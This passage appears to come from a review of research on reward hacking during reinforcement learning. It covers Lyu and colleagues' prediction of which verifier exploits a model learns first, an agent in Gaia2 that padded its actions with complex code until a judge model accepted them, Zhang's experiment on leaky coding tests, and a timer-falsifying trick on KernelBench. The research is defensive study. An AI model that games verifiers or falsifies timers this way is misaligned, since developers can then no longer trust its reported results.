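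Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 answers matched any of these patterns, and three training runs without further preparation led to no exploitation. Lyu and colleagues therefore first taught the model to write each pattern occasionally, at one of three rates, and measured the exposures before training began. The model came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in six, and the one that the model wrote most often in two.

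In the main runs, the taught patterns made up about a quarter of the examples used to prepare the model, far more than ordinary data would contain. Lyu and colleagues therefore made six more runs with only two patterns, at 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. The prediction was right in all six.

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. The training method scores each answer relative to seven others to the same problem. Most honest answers to a hard problem fail, so training reinforces an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as strongly as it would on an easy problem.

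Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In four of the six two-pattern runs, the model first exploited the pattern that the judge accepted less often. In three of those four, it began to exploit the other pattern 10, 20 or 130 steps later, and that pattern had replaced the first by the end. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the previously dominant pattern in two runs, the model began to exploit another one only 10 and 20 steps later than it had begun to exploit the first. Developers therefore need to know about several exploits, including some with low exposure at the start.

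These results suggest that a team with an archive of exploits could rank them by sampling a few thousand answers from the starting model and multiplying how often each exploit appears by how often the verifier accepts it. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 answers would, at that rate, earn about eight rewards in 300 steps, even if the verifier always accepted it. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the model had earned between 234 and 804 rewards from a pattern before it was clearly exploiting it. The model could still learn the rare exploit with longer training, and a larger model might produce it more often.

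All of this evidence comes from one small model and from patterns the researchers already knew. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents, reports an exploit that nobody planted. During training, an agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code until the judge model inside the verifier wrongly accepted them. The developers stopped the exploit by adding a check on the style of the output.

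### Training on leaky tests

A flawed verifier may also do little damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this in July in an experiment with its main questions and criteria fixed in advance. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 short programming tasks, with five random seeds, in two versions that differed only in the tests used for the reward. One used the original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs. The other used a different set of about a hundred per task.

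Zhang found that leaky tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points but hardly reduced the model's ability. After 400 training steps, Zhang compared the models on new tasks, using the larger kind of test set. The model trained on the leaky tests solved 0.2 percentage points fewer of the tasks. The plausible range extended to a disadvantage of 0.75 points, half the limit Zhang had set in advance for calling the harm small.

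The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set also stayed nearly level during training, at about 15 percent. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and found that just under half were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the larger test set, or because they followed a different but reasonable convention.

As in Lyu and colleagues' study, sampling the model before training was informative. Zhang drew 16 programs per task and measured how many of those that passed the leaky tests failed the larger set. This count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The models already made most of the characteristic mistakes before training, so the leaky tests seem to have rewarded existing errors rather than produced new ones.

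Two other small models showed the same pattern. Zhang also trained both for 800 steps and again found no growth in exploitation, although the experiment on one of them could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so the result may not apply to large agents that work for hours.

The two studies probably reached different results because their exploits differ in how many problems they work on. A phrase that fools a judge works on many problems, so each success makes the model more likely to use it on the next one. A wrong program that passes three weak tests helps with only one task. On the task whose tests accepted the most wrong programs, all 55 were different, which left the model little to generalize from. Some exploits of coding verifiers also work on many tasks, which makes them more dangerous. For example,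 all the KernelBench tasks use the same evaluation program, so a trick that falsifies its timer works on every task.
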